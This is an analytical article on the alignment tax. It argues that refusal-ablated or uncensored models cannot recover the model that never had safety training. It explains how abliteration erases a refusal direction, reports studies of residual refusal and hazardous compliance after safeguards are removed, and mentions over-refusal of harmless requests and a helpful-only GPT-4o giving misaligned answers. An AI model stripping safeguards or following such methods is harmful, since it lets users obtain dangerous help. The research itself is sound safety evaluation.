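# Why stripping safety training does not recover the model that would have existed without it

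## The alignment tax and the models used to estimate it

The alignment tax is the capability a language model loses because its developer trained it to be safe. Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse requests for help with crime, violence or abuse. If this training also makes a model worse at mathematics, coding or everyday questions, that loss is part of the tax. The size of the tax affects how much safety training a developer can do without losing too much capability, and whether cautious developers fall behind careless ones.

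Measuring the loss from safety training requires comparing a model that had it with the same model made without it. Developers seldom publish a version without safety training, and often never make one. People outside the companies therefore substitute a published model whose refusals someone has removed. If this stripped model beats the official one on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), they attribute the difference to safety training. Whether that is correct depends on how chat models are made and what removing the refusals does to them.

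### How developers make a chat model

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, scientific papers and computer code, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. All later training is called post-training.

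*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes the usual training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good responses. Developers call this instruction tuning when the examples pair instructions with answers. Preference training uses judgements about which answers are better. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher predicted scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. Many developers now add a last round of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

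Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, offers the clearest view of where safety data enters this sequence, because the institute published the data and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days for the version with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and post-training took about nine. Supervised fine-tuning for Olmo 3 Instruct, the variant that answers without writing out its reasoning, used about 2.15 million prompts. Some 110,000 of these, or 5 percent, came from three safety datasets, and the rest covered chat, mathematics, coding, science, tool use and other languages. In preference training, about 27,000 of the 260,000 prompts were for safety. Reinforcement learning then used general chat, mathematics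 and code.

Most of the change in behaviour happens early in post-training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares successive 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 on two collections of hazardous requests. On SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0 percent of the time. Supervised fine-tuning cut the rate to 3.0 percent in the Instruct variant, preference training raised it again, and the final version's rate was 3.9 percent. On AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4 percent to 4.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning and ended at 9.8 percent.

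Training data that isn't labelled as safety data can also make a model behave more safely. Ettinger and colleagues extended reinforcement learning for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, instruction following and chat, and its score on their safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6. Developers can also add safety material before post-training, so even a base model may already reflect safety work. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic texts to the pretraining data to improve a model's later conduct, with only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

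### The tax as a subtraction

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the alignment tax as the difference between two scores:

Δ = Φ(θ₀) − Φ(θ₁)

Here θ₀ is the model's parameters before safety training, θ₁ is its parameters afterwards, and Φ is the score on a set of general tests. A model that scored 70 before and 67 after has an alignment tax of three points. A negative tax means that the model's score improved.

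The estimated tax depends on which model counts as the one before safety training. Sun and colleagues define θ₀ as the pretrained model, but their experiments start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, two released chat models that had already been through post-training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) applies the same subtraction to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and uses the reasoning model just before safety training as its baseline. These baselines can produce very different estimates because post-training also teaches skills. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct improved from 74.4 after supervised fine-tuning to 93.4 in its final version on MATH, a set of competition problems. Subtracting the final score from the earlier one gives a tax of −19 points, which is almost no evidence about the effect of safety training.

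The definition requires the counterfactual model, the one the developer would have obtained by the same process without the safety training. That still leaves some choice about what should replace the missing data.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of an alignment tax to the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in earlier machine learning, where training a system to withstand deliberately distorted inputs could lower its accuracy on ordinary ones. OpenAI met a related problem in 2022 when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some benchmark scores fell even though OpenAI mixed in pretraining updates to limit the losses. The survey follows the idea through Lin and colleagues' 2024 work on RLHF to a 2025 paper on reasoning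 models by Huang and colleagues, which used the name "safety tax".

Both names imply that safety always involves some loss, which the evidence does not establish. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, notes that studies under this heading measure several different trade-offs, and it recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the tax to safety updates that disturb parameters other skills rely on. They also list more ordinary causes, namely the choice of data, badly calibrated refusals, training settings and sensitive benchmarks.

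### Why outsiders can seldom compute it

Companies that publish a model's weights (its parameters) usually release the finished chat model and sometimes the base model. Alibaba released Qwen 3 32B without a base model, as Ettinger and colleagues note. Developers usually don't release the checkpoints they save between training stages.

Access to the checkpoints would not always help, because a model with all of the ordinary post-training and none of the safety training may never have existed. Developers train on safety and ordinary examples together. The Olmo 3 team even started the supervised fine-tuning of Instruct from a checkpoint of the reasoning variant, which had already trained on about 90,000 safety prompts. The Allen Institute released its checkpoints, but none on the path from the base model to Instruct has the ordinary instruction tuning without the safety data, so someone would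 have to train that model specially.

The developer can at least run small trials. While choosing their data, Ettinger and colleagues took a basic mixture of 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time, and trained a model on each combination. For the reasoning variant, adding safety data raised the average over nine benchmarks from 39.2 to 40.9. Nearly all of the gain came from AlpacaEval, which tests chat quality, and IFEval, which tests following precise instructions. For the Instruct variant, adding safety data lowered the average over eight benchmarks from 29.0 to 27.0, the worst result of the eight categories they tried. The largest drop was on the coding test HumanEval, from 23.2 to 14.0, or about 15 of its 164 problems.

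The same broad category of data thus appeared helpful in one mixture and harmful in another. Neither trial measures the tax on the finished Olmo 3, because the team ran both on earlier Olmo 2 models with a fraction of the final data. But the trials show that even someone with the full recipe cannot assume whether the effect will be positive or negative.

Training two models from scratch, one with safety training and one without, would be a more controlled experiment, but Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, judge it prohibitively expensive. They add that because companies keep their safety data private, outsiders cannot guarantee that a separately trained model differs from the released one only in lacking that data. Any other difference in training would also affect the scores.

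### Uncensored fine-tunes and refusal ablation

The older substitute is the uncensored fine-tune, a model trained further, or trained on filtered data, so that it rarely refuses. Such models have circulated since at least 2023, when the developer Eric Hartford released Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored. Hartford's *uncensored models* explains that a developer takes a base model such as Meta's LLaMA and fine-tunes it on an instruction dataset. If the dataset contains refusals, the model learns to refuse, and a different selection of examples produces a different model.

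WizardLM is a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on 70,000 pairs of instructions and answers generated with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. The training set for WizardLM-13B-Uncensored, according to a description quoted in Willison's *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils*, was a subset that left out responses containing "alignment / moralizing". The uncensored version was fine-tuned separately on fewer examples, not made by removing anything from a finished model. Other models are also called uncensored but are made by training a released chat model until it complies.

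There are now thousands of uncensored models, though the totals depend on what each study counts. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identifies 11,598 among more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. The security firm 10a Labs, in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), found 3,471 originals, each of which other users had repackaged 2.4 times on average. Both totals cover models made by various methods.

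Since 2024, many of these models have come from refusal ablation, also called abliteration, which relies on a finding about how chat models represent refusal internally. As a model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and each layer of the network updates the list. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and ask whether a direction in that space corresponds to a particular behaviour.

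In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they compared the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions and used the differences to choose one direction. When they erased that direction, the models gave unsafe answers to requests from a set of 100 that they had otherwise almost always refused. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga can be dangerous.

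Refusal ablation deletes the part of the activations that lies along the refusal direction and leaves the rest unchanged. An equivalent change to the weights makes the deletion permanent by stopping the model from producing that part. Neither version requires further training.

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) calls abliteration the standard recipe behind popular uncensored models. Part of its appeal is that it costs less than extensive fine-tuning, as the LessWrong post *what does abliteration actually cost* notes. It also appeals to anyone interested in the alignment tax, because an ablated model seems to be the released model with one thing missing. An uncensored fine-tune, by contrast, has learned from new or different examples, which may have taught it other things besides compliance. The first measurements encouraged the view that ablation changes little else. On MMLU,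 a broad test of academic knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 79.9 before the edit and 79.8 after it. Most other changes that Arditi and colleagues recorded were about as small, apart from a consistent drop on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

Arditi and colleagues were more guarded about what they had deleted. They named the "refusal direction" for what it does, and allowed that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or no concept with a simple name. They also considered all their measures of a model's coherence flawed. They aimed to show that such a direction exists and controls refusal, not to reconstruct a model that had never had safety training, and all their comparisons are between the edited model and the released one.

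### From a gap in scores to a tax

People began citing stripped models as evidence of an alignment tax in public discussion of the early uncensored fine-tunes. Analytics India Magazine's *Uncensored Models Outperform Aligned Language Models* reported that Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored ranked near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public table of benchmark results, in competition with LLaMA and Falcon, and offered the alignment tax as the explanation. But LLaMA and Falcon are different models with different training, so comparing scores with them cannot isolate the effect of safety training. The Hugging Face page for StarChat-beta, a coding assistant, made a more specific claim, that removing the built-in alignment of the model's training dataset had raised its leaderboard performance. In *"Uncensoring" vs gen quality*, a Hugging Face user, ocramz, asked to see the experiment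 scripts behind this claim.

In a later academic study, Yoon and colleagues made the comparison more carefully to test whether safety training reduces helpfulness more in some languages than in others. They took four large released models and used a refusal-ablated version of each as the "unaligned" baseline. Both versions answered harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, in six languages, and GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. They defined the Safety Cost as the share of comparisons that the ablated version won. In most cases it was higher for other languages than for English, but for Qwen3-32B it was higher for English.

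Yoon and colleagues also checked their substitute, the ablated Qwen3-32B, against a matched pair of models. They trained two copies of the base Qwen3-8B on the same 60,000 instructions and gave one 20,000 more ordinary examples and the other 20,000 safety examples. With both methods, the estimated alignment tax was highest in English. The matched pair and ablation gave similar estimates for English, at 57.9 and 57.4 percent, but different ones for Chinese, at 41.5 and 55.6 percent. Yoon and colleagues attribute the difference for Chinese to the Chinese-heavy safety training of the released model. The agreement is some evidence for the ranking of languages within one model family. It cannot confirm the size of the tax because the pair differs from the released model in both scale and training, and Yoon and colleagues say the experiment does not recover what the released models lost.

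In the everyday version of the argument, people compare benchmark scores without a matched pair of models. If the stripped model scores X points higher than the released model, they treat this observed gap as the alignment tax and conclude that safety training lowered the score by X points.

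## What a stripped model would have to match: the logic of the comparison

The alignment tax is a claim about the effect of safety training. Nobody can observe the same model both with and without that training, so an estimate needs another model to stand in for the missing one. In a medical trial, the stand-in is a control group of patients who never took the drug. A stripped model is more like a patient who took the drug and then had a second treatment to suppress its most visible effect. Both the released model and the stripped model went through safety training, so the difference between their scores measures the effect of removing the refusals. That difference equals the alignment tax only if the stripped model scores the same as the model would have without safety training.

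### Three candidates for the missing model

A developer could leave out safety training by stopping after pretraining, by running the rest of post-training without the safety data, or by running it with other data in place of the safety data. Each choice produces a different model, so the safety tax depends on which model is used for comparison.

Sun and colleagues use the pretrained base model as the baseline in their formula. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly describes the first study of the alignment tax, by Askell and colleagues in 2021, as a comparison with "raw or unaligned" models. A tax measured from the base model is the net effect of all post-training, including the skills the model gains.

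The base model may also have had safety training already, as in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), which adds safety reasoning in a stage between pretraining and post-training. With Qwen3-4B, attacks succeeded 11.4 percent of the time against a model that had only the later fine-tuning and 5.9 percent of the time against one that also had the mid-training stage. The safer model also had a higher utility score, 75.0 percent compared with 63.7. Its additional training may explain part of the gain, but the result shows that more safety training can accompany better general performance.

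*Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an earlier family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports a direct trial of the same post-training without safety data. The team fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on its full set of instruction data and another on the same data without the safety datasets. Leaving them out lowered the average over 12 tests from 60.1 to 58.0, but most of that drop came from the safety score, which fell from 93.1 to 74.7. The average on the other 11 tests fell by 0.6 points, from 57.1 to 56.5. On individual tests, the model without safety data did better on MATH (32.6 against 31.5) and worse on IFEval (71.0 against 72.8).

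Differences this small are close to the variation between training runs. When the team repeated the full fine-tuning with five random seeds, the 12-test average ranged from 59.8 to 60.1. For the 70-billion-parameter version, three seeds gave averages from 70.0 to 72.6, so comparing a single pair of runs at that size could easily miss a loss of one or two points.

The model trained without safety data still scored 74.7 on safety. It evidently picked up some safe behaviour from the pretrained model or the ordinary data, which included many answers written by GPT-4o, a model that refuses some requests. A stripped model that complies with almost everything therefore doesn't match the model trained without safety data even in how often it refuses.

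Deleting the safety data also makes the training set smaller and changes the proportions of everything else in it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a study of how to find training data that weakens safety, includes a control that removed examples at random. For Qwen 3 1.7B, this raised the IFEval score from 37.2 to 45.2, although the score with the full data was very uncertain (±7.4). For a Llama model, the score rose only from 43.8 to 44.2. Someone who saw such a rise after removing safety data could easily credit it to the absence of safety training.

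Replacing the safety data, as Yoon and colleagues did for their matched pair, keeps the amount of training the same, but the tax then depends on the replacement. In the Tülu 3 trials, leaving out the mathematics data cut the MATH score from 31.5 to 23.5. If a developer replaced the safety data with more mathematics problems, the resulting model might do better at mathematics, and the "tax" would include that improvement. A tax measured this way can appear even if the safety examples do no harm.

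An experiment by Sun and colleagues shows why the replacement matters. They fine-tuned the released Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, and its IFEval score fell from 67.3 to 57.1 and its MMLU score from 71.1 to 70.0. Mixing in 10,000 general examples raised IFEval only to 58.6 and lowered MMLU further, to 67.4. Their main comparison has no model trained on the general examples alone, so some of the ten-point loss on IFEval may come from further training a finished chat model, whatever the examples contain.

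"The same process without the safety training" could mean deleting the safety data or replacing it with other data. Replacement is more useful to a developer deciding how to spend a fixed training budget, while deletion bears more directly on whether safety training does harm. A stripped model is not guaranteed to match the result of either, because it has already been trained on the safety data.

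Companies can make closer substitutes for a model that never had safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and says that outside evaluators may test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. A company that trains for refusal and other goals together has to build such a version specially, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues note in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025).

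Even a developer's own version of a model without refusals can differ from the safety-trained model in more than refusal. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI's helpful-only version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at a rate of 7 percent before any further fine-tuning, and attributes this to the helpful-only training.

### What the observed gap contains

Suppose the released model would answer R percent of a benchmark's items correctly if it attempted all of them, and the counterfactual model would answer C percent correctly. The true tax is T = C − R.

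The stripped model starts with the released model's ability, R. Removing the refusals may recover some of the tax. If N points of the tax remain, the recovery is T − N. The edit may also damage the model, at a cost of D points. Whoever makes the derivative may train it on new data or change its chat template, the formatting that separates the user's message from the model's reply. These changes add E points, or subtract them if E is negative. Finally, people are more likely to publish and notice derivatives that score well. If the one they test is S points better than is typical for its method, its score is

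R + (T − N) − D + E + S

The released model may refuse some items that it could have answered correctly. If these refusals count as wrong answers and cost it F points, its strict score is R − F. Subtracting this from the stripped model's score gives

observed gap = T − N − D + E + S + F

or, in words,

observed gap = true tax − tax not undone − damage from the edit + effect of added training or templates + selection + refusals scored as wrong

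When the stripped model also refuses some items, F is the released model's loss from refusals minus the stripped model's.

The true tax can be positive or negative, as the Tülu 3 trial illustrates, although some definitions don't allow for a negative one. Wang and colleagues define the safety tax as a loss that fine-tuning on safety data will "inevitably" cause. Bowen and colleagues say that a model without safety measures should have similar or greater capabilities in uncontroversial areas. If safety training improved a skill and the edit preserved the improvement, both the true tax and the "tax not undone" are negative.

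Added training can help or hurt, and so can a template. An early version of the Tülu 3 fine-tuning averaged between 51.6 and 53.0 depending on which of five templates the team trained with. Fafuła had to repeat part of an experiment because one published stripped model came with an outdated template that garbled the system prompt. Selection usually raises the gap, though selecting for bad examples would lower it. The edit could also improve a score by chance, making D negative. Refusals raise the gap if the released model loses more points to them than the stripped model does.

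Scores alone can't show how much of a stripped model's loss is tax that the edit didn't undo and how much is damage from the edit. Suppose a stripped model is one point worse at mathematics than the counterfactual model would have been. Safety training might have weakened its mathematics in a way the edit did not repair, or safety training might have done no harm and the edit might have caused the whole loss. The stripped model has the same score in both cases. The size of the combined loss is also unknown, because nobody has the counterfactual model.

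The observed gap also excludes any permanent tax. If safety training lowered a model's score by two points and removing it left 1.5 of them unrecovered, the gap is half a point. The gap is the same if safety training lowered the score by ten points and removal left 9.5 unrecovered. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. No jailbreak could recover a capability that the model had actually lost in safety training.

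Two experiments give some reason to doubt that reversing a model's behaviour undoes everything the training did, though neither involved removing refusals. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training models on a task and then training them in the opposite direction until their behaviour scored as it had at the start. The models still gave the first-stage data a higher probability than the untouched base model did, and the difference tended to be larger when the first stage was longer. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) compares two routes to the same final setting in preference training. Models that passed through a different setting on the way ended with a worse average score on logic, −0.12 against +0.29 over five random seeds, though they had also trained for twice as long.

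### Two models with the same gap

The following numbers are invented. They describe two stripped models that each score 3.0 points higher than the released model they came from.

| Contribution to the gap, in points | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| True tax | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Tax not undone | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| Damage from the edit | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Effect of added training or templates | +0.8 | +0.8 |
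| Selection | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Refusals scored as wrong | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| **Observed gap** | **3.0** | **3.0** |

Safety training reduced model A's ability, but treating the whole gap between the stripped and released models as that loss overstates it by half. Removing the refusals recovered 0.5 points, while damage from the edit lowered the score by 1.0, so the edit alone left the model slightly less able than before. Safety training did not reduce model B's ability. The edit made model B worse, and the stripped version's whole advantage over the released model comes from extra training, selection and how the benchmark scores refusals.

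A larger benchmark would measure the 3.0 points more precisely but would not show which of these explanations is correct. Showing that requires knowing how people made and chose the derivative, which items the released model refused, and how a model without safety training would have performed.

### When the gap is a bound

Even if the gap is not the tax, it can limit how large or small the tax could be. Rearranging the equation gives

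T = observed gap + (N + D) − (E + S + F)

The gap is a lower bound on the tax when the damage and the tax not undone together are at least as large as the other three contributions, E, S and F. A researcher can try to arrange this by editing the released weights without further training, keeping the original template, reporting every edited model instead of only the best one, and using a test on which refusals do not affect the score. E, S and F would then be close to zero, and the true tax would be at least as large as the gap if neither the damage nor the tax not undone is negative.

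Large capability gains after editing would set a strong lower bound on the capability lost to safety training, if the conditions for such a bound held. But in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), the average capability change for 42 edited models ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. Even if every condition held, these figures would be compatible with both a negligible loss and a large one that the edits failed to undo.

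The gap is an upper bound on the tax if removal undid the entire tax and damaged nothing, and if added training, selection and refusals did not lower the gap. A gap of three points would then mean a tax of at most three. People who describe removal as perfectly clean are making these assumptions, but they often quote the gap as the tax itself. The two are equal only if the other contributions are all zero or cancel out.

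Knowing the original model's score makes a bound much easier to defend. Nikolić and colleagues took existing models and made them refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, so they knew how each model had performed beforehand. The best jailbreaks brought performance back almost to the original level. The researchers concluded that the alignment tax was at most small, since a model that can still reach nearly its old score can't have lost much ability. But this limits only the tax from the refusals they added, not any ability the models had lost earlier through the companies' own safety training.

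### Lost ability and lost answers

A model may refuse a question it could have answered correctly. Whether that refusal counts toward the alignment tax depends on what the tax is meant to measure.

If a lower benchmark score is meant to show lost ability, counting a refusal as a wrong answer is a measurement error, because the model may have the skill and only be declining to use it. If the score is meant to show how many correct answers users receive, the refusal is a real loss. A biology student who is refused an answer to a harmless question about viruses doesn't benefit from the model knowing it.

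Suppose that neither the stripped nor the counterfactual version of either invented model refuses any benchmark items. For model A, safety training reduced ability by 2.0 points and refusals lowered the score by another 1.5, so delivered performance fell by 3.5. For model B, ability did not fall, but delivered performance fell by 1.5. The observed gap is 3.0 for both models, which matches none of these losses.

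Stripped models are better evidence of how much refusals limit a model's usefulness than of how much safety training weakens its abilities, because the edit removes refusals. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* also tested edited models on 350 harmless requests, and unnecessary refusals fell significantly for 41 of the 42. Users of the released models were therefore losing some answers for no safety benefit. Safety training is meant to produce refusals on hazardous questions, so a benchmark that includes such questions can record successful training as lost performance. A developer could also reduce unnecessary refusals by calibrating them better, but that might not restore a skill that safety training had weakened.

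### The case for stripped models

The best argument for using stripped models is that the public alternatives are usually worse. Models from other companies differ in much more than safety training, and the pretrained base lacks instruction tuning as well as safety training. A stripped model shares the released model's architecture, pretraining, and training in mathematics, coding and chat. A researcher who uses refusal ablation and keeps the template unchanged also avoids the effects of added training, and the method takes so little compute that the researcher can compare dozens of models.

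The argument also has a plausible mechanism. If safety training mostly taught the model when to refuse and left its other skills alone, then deleting the refusal signal could closely approximate the model that would have existed without that training. The single direction that Arditi and colleagues found is consistent with this, as are experiments on other kinds of fine-tuning. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), researchers trained language models to stop producing a particular feature in stories. The models could still identify the forbidden feature, and further training could get them to include it in their stories again.

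*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studies how models forget, using an artificial language whose grammar the researchers know completely. They trained models on the full grammar, deleted some of its rules, and continued training on sequences from the reduced version. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules, but their internal representations of those rules deteriorated only after far more fine-tuning. If refusal training works the same way, a short round might hide abilities that an edit can expose again, while a long one might wear them down. An outsider with only the released weights usually doesn't know how much safety training a company did, and can't infer from a toy grammar how much it would take to wear down a commercial model's abilities.

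Removing a model's refusal mechanism also reverses only part of what safety training may have changed. *EvalSafetyGap* reviews studies that locate refusal in particular components of some models. It concludes that some refusal behaviour may be modular, but warns against inferring that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. Safety training could affect how cautiously a model gives advice or how it handles uncertainty, and those changes might remain after the refusals are gone.

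The case is therefore strongest when researchers perform the ablation themselves, on a model with light safety training, and test skills that have little to do with caution. It is much weaker for a popular uncensored model whose maker used new data, even if the two models being compared share a base.

### What released weights can do when they do not refuse

Stripped models are much better suited to a question about misuse. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can modify it, so its behaviour with the refusals intact is little guide to what a determined user could get from it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that a worst-case assessment of such a model requires studying how much harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI did this for its gpt-oss models and reported that the modified versions did not reach its thresholds for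 high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a released model and the same model with its safeguards removed. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. To estimate what a malicious user could obtain, they multiplied each model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects by the share of openly dangerous requests it complied with.

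The accuracy measure excludes the effect of refusals. For each question, it takes whichever of the answers A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability, even if the model would have been more likely to begin a refusal. This removes F from the equation. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55 percent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 percent for the largest, and removing the safeguards changed it very little. But most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5 percent of the dangerous requests, while the stripped versions complied with up to 95 percent. The safety gap grew with model size, because larger models had more knowledge to provide once they stopped refusing.

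For this purpose, the counterfactual model is irrelevant, because a malicious user would have the stripped model, including any damage from the edit. Selecting among stripped models can even be useful, since a worst-case test should look for the most capable one. But damage does matter if another method would have caused less of it, because an evaluator who tried only the more damaging method might underestimate the danger. Dombrowski and colleagues used another model to judge answers to 100 harmless trivia questions and found that fine-tuning typically lowered answer quality by 10 to 30 percentage points, while refusal ablation had little effect.

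The estimate has its own weakness because the accuracy questions are mostly harmless. If a model is worse at carrying out dangerous requests than at answering related exam questions, multiplying accuracy by compliance overstates what it can do.

Dombrowski and colleagues also suggest that Meta's safety measures mainly reduced compliance without affecting dangerous capabilities. Their results show that the released Llama models still had a great deal of hazardous knowledge, which is enough to establish a risk, but not that safety training left all such knowledge intact. If training had permanently removed some of it, the released and stripped models would both lack it and would still score the same.

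## Benchmarks before and after refusal ablation: refusal that remains and capability that is lost

A stripped model can stand in for the counterfactual model only if the edit removed the refusals and left the model's other abilities unchanged. Researchers can check both conditions by testing a released model before and after they edit it.

In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, did this with ten models that form five pairs, each an older and a newer release from the same developer. Two pairs come from the Qwen family and one each from Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small. The models have 4 to 32 billion parameters. Young applied four or five kinds of refusal ablation to each model, producing 42 edited models. All but one of these methods delete one or a few directions. The exception, called the broader edit below, adjusts the weights until the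 model processes harmful requests much as it processes harmless ones. For each model and method, an automated search tried many versions of the edit and kept the one with the fewest refusals among those that passed a check for side effects.

### How much refusal remains

Young gave the original and edited models 972 harmful requests that the search had not used, then identified refusals with WildGuard, a language model trained to classify such exchanges. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model refused.

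| Model | Before editing | Lowest after an edit | Highest after an edit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8 | 3.9 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 14.0 | 74.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3 | 26.6 | 73.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 | 0.6 | 90.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2 | 3.6 | 33.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1 | 10.8 | 68.3 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 32.8 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6 | 4.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 4.7 | 52.6 |
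| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5 | 18.0 | 73.8 |

Residual refusal ranged from 0.6 to 90.1 percent, and both extremes came from edits of Gemma-4-31B. The edit that left 90.1 percent failed, since the original model refused 89.3 percent. In the search, every version of that edit that noticeably reduced refusals exceeded the limit on side effects about thirtyfold. The next highest figure was 74.3 percent, for an edited Qwen3.8-27B. The broader edit left the least refusal on four of the ten models, and edits that delete one or a few directions did better on the other six.

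These numbers depend heavily on chance, because the search begins with randomly chosen versions of an edit. Young repeated the search with a different random seed for all ten combinations of model and method in the smallest pair. Residual refusal changed significantly in every case, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. After the broader edit, the newer of the two small models kept 14.2 points more refusal than the older one with the first seed, but the same amount with the second. Young did not repeat the search for the eight larger models, so nobody knows how much their figures would vary.

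Young mainly asked whether newer models resist removal better than their predecessors. After the edits that delete directions, Olmo-3.1-32B refused 36.9 points more often on average than OLMo-2-32B. In the other pairs, the differences ranged from −1.2 to +17.3 points, and most could be due to chance. The differences also depended on the type of request. Newer Gemma models kept 49.3 points more refusal than older ones on 200 requests for malicious code, but 6.8 points less on the other 772 requests.

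One model labeled "abliterated" may answer nearly everything while another still refuses most harmful requests. Someone who compares a stripped model with its original can't assume a standard amount of refusal remains.

### Judges disagree about what a refusal is

The percentages also depend on how refusals are counted. The simplest method, used in the search in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot". Near the start of the answers, the part used in the search, the phrase count and WildGuard gave almost the same average over the 42 edited models. On individual models they differed by an average of 7.0 points, with the phrase count sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Over the full answers, the phrase count was 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's, mainly because edited models often answer the request but add warnings late in the answer.

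The judges disagreed more after editing. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance, fell from 0.73 on the original models to 0.39 on the edited ones. WildGuard agreed much better with a second language model, Qwen3Guard, with a kappa of 0.90 before editing and 0.82 after. This is only partly reassuring, because two similar judges can make the same mistakes. WildGuard also comes from the institute that makes OLMo, and both OLMo models were trained on prompts released with it. The difference between the two OLMo models was 32.3 points using Qwen3Guard's labels, close to the 36.9 using WildGuard's. Nobody checked the labels by hand, so the study can't establish which judge is right when they disagree.

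Different ways of counting refusals can produce a much larger gap. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), an earlier study of smaller models, applied two methods to the same 900 answers. A phrase count found that 72.2 percent were not refusals, while a trained classifier found 95.7 percent. Most of the answers on which the two methods differed contained a disclaimer but went on to respond.

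An answer that isn't a refusal may still give the user nothing harmful. Of the larger edited models' answers that WildGuard did not classify as refusals, a separate classifier labeled 75.1 percent harmful, and WildGuard labeled only 55.8 percent harmful. Some of the rest may be vague or useless. Residual refusal measures how often a model declines, so a low rate doesn't establish that the model is as capable with harmful requests as with ordinary ones.

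### How much capability changes

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* measures capability with five tests: IFEval, HumanEval, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and MBPP (another set of short programming problems). Across the 42 edited models, the average score on the five tests fell by about half a point. Changes for individual models ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points, and about a third of the models gained slightly.

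Most of these changes are too small to interpret individually. The standard error of a single score was between 0.7 and 3.9 points, so a difference of one or two points could easily be noise. The clear losses were mostly in programming. After the broader edit, OLMo-2-32B fell from 44.0 to 30.8 on MBPP, solving 66 fewer of the 500 problems. After a different edit, Gemma-4-31B solved 42 fewer problems on the same test.

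The effect of an edit also varied between closely related models. All four edits of OLMo-2-32B lowered its average by 1.1 to 4.2 points, while all four edits of its successor, Olmo-3.1-32B, raised that model's average by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

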